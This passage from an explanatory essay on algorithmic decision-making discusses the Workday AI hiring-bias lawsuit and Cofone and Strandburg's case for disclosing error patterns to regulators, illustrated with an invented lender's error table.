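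A low ratio is evidence of discrimination, but not proof. If older people apply more often for competitive jobs, the tool can pass them less often overall without treating anyone differently by age. Suppose one job accepts 40% of both younger and older applicants, and another accepts 10% of each. If 80% of younger applicants apply for the first job, 80% of older applicants apply for the second, and the rest apply for the other job, the overall rates are 34% for younger applicants and 16% for older ones. The applicants suing Workday therefore need figures for comparable people seeking comparable jobs, across many employers that may have set up the software differently. Companies can also defend a screening method that disadvantages a group by showing that it serves a legitimate purpose, such as measuring skills the job requires.

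Judge Rita Lin has let most of the case continue. In July 2024, she accepted that Workday could plausibly be acting as an agent of the employers, and so could be liable under discrimination law. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reports that she dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally. In May 2025, she conditionally certified the age claim as a collective action, so other rejected applicants aged 40 or over could receive notice and choose to join. Courts apply a lenient test at that stage, and Workday can ask for a stricter review once there is more evidence.

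On 22 June 2026, Lin largely refused to dismiss an amended version of the complaint, as Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) reports. She allowed claims under federal disability law and California's employment discrimination law, but dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. One surviving claim is that the software filters people by proxies such as employment gaps, which are more common among people who have been ill.

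Workday had argued that California law shouldn't protect people applying for jobs in other states. Lawyers discussing the ruling on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explain that the applicants had alleged that Workday not only had its headquarters in California but also produced the scores and rejections through its operations there. At this stage, a judge asks whether the alleged facts would support a claim if they were true. No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

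Workday denies the claims. It says that its technology looks only at job qualifications, not traits such as race or age, and that its customers keep full control of hiring. Looking only at qualifications wouldn't rule out bias, because employment history can be a proxy for age. How much control customers exercise depends on facts that the case may bring out, including whether recruiters see the applicants the software screens out and, if so, how often they overrule its ranking. Customers' control over hiring doesn't help applicants whom recruiters never see.

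The applicants may obtain such facts through discovery, in which each side can require the other to hand over relevant evidence. That evidence could include scores and outcomes by age, employers' settings, the results of Workday's own bias tests and perhaps details of the models. The outcome data would show whether there is a gap between age groups, and the model details could help explain it or point to a fairer alternative. Courts often restrict commercially sensitive material to lawyers and experts, so the public may see little of it. Suing can still give applicants evidence that no single applicant or recruiter could gather, but this lawsuit had taken more than three years to reach the June 2026 ruling.

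### When companies choose to be opaque

Cofone and Strandburg argue that much opacity is a choice, and that companies can disclose more about even the most complex models than people claim. A company can always describe the training data, the system's objective and how often it errs. Cofone and Strandburg analyse secrecy as a principal–agent problem, in which someone acts on another's behalf but has interests of their own. In their view, organisations that make consequential decisions are to some degree agents of the public. These organisations can use secrecy to hide a cheap or biased system, so the public shouldn't simply accept their reasons for secrecy.

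They propose that regulators start with patterns of errors and outcomes across groups. Large disparities would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the company could rebut by justifying them. Here is an invented lender with 1,000 applicants in each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 800 | 800 |
| Would repay, but rejected | 40 | 120 |
| Would default | 200 | 200 |
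| Would default, but accepted | 100 | 20 |
| Correct decisions | 86% | 86% |

The lender is equally accurate for both groups, but its mistakes mostly favour applicants in group A and hurt those in group B. An overall accuracy figure, which is roughly what Article 13 guarantees, would not show this.

The lender can't observe the second row, because it never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. It does know that 11.6% of the people it accepted from group A defaulted, compared with 2.9% from group B. That suggests it held group B to a stricter standard, though the default rates could also differ if group A had more borderline applicants. An employer likewise never learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed, so in hiring the trigger would usually have to be a difference in selection rates, which is weaker evidence of unfairness than a difference in errors.

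Results from small samples can also mislead. If a tool passes 20% of all applicants regardless of age, there is about a one in five chance of it passing two or fewer of any 20 older applicants. Chance could therefore trigger an investigation of a small employer, or let a biased tool escape one. A vendor such as Workday has far more data, which is a reason to place the duty on vendors as well as employers.

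Measuring group differences also requires knowing who belongs to which group. The EU's 2026 amendments let more makers and deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The amendments don't require companies to publish the results.

Companies commonly object that people will game a system once they know how it works. Cofone and Strandburg accept that this happens, but argue that disclosure makes it a serious risk only if four conditions hold:

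- The system relies on an imperfect proxy for what it is meant to measure.
- The disclosure concerns something that applicants can change.
- Changing it is worth the cost to them.
- The change improves their result without making them any more deserving of it.

Disclosing the lender's postcode rule could meet all four conditions, because an applicant might give a friend's address. Disclosing the points for age would not, because applicants can't change their age. An applicant who learned that unpaid bills lowered her score and then paid them would be a better borrower, so the lender would have no reason to object to disclosing that rule. A lender worried about applicants using friends' addresses could disclose the postcode rule to a regulator without telling applicants.

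The other common objection to disclosure is that competitors will copy a system without paying to develop it. That concern is legitimate when a company develops a product at its own expense and sells it to many customers. Cofone and Strandburg argue that it is much weaker when a government pays for a custom system, because the contract already covers the cost of development. They add that competitors can normally take a secret product apart and copy it, which limits how long the secret lasts. Competitors may never get the chance to do this with a scoring system that runs only inside one company, so legal protection for it could last longer than the company needs to recover its investment.

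These arguments best support disclosure to regulators. An error table would give recruiters and loan officers little help in deciding a particular case, and it wouldn't tell a rejected applicant what happened to her own application. A regulator could use the table to choose which companies to investigate, but a company that knew this might improve its figures without improving its decisions. The invented lender could give both groups the same rate of wrongful rejection by turning away another 80 good borrowers from group A, which would help nobody in group B. A regulator would therefore also need to see how the company had closed the gap.
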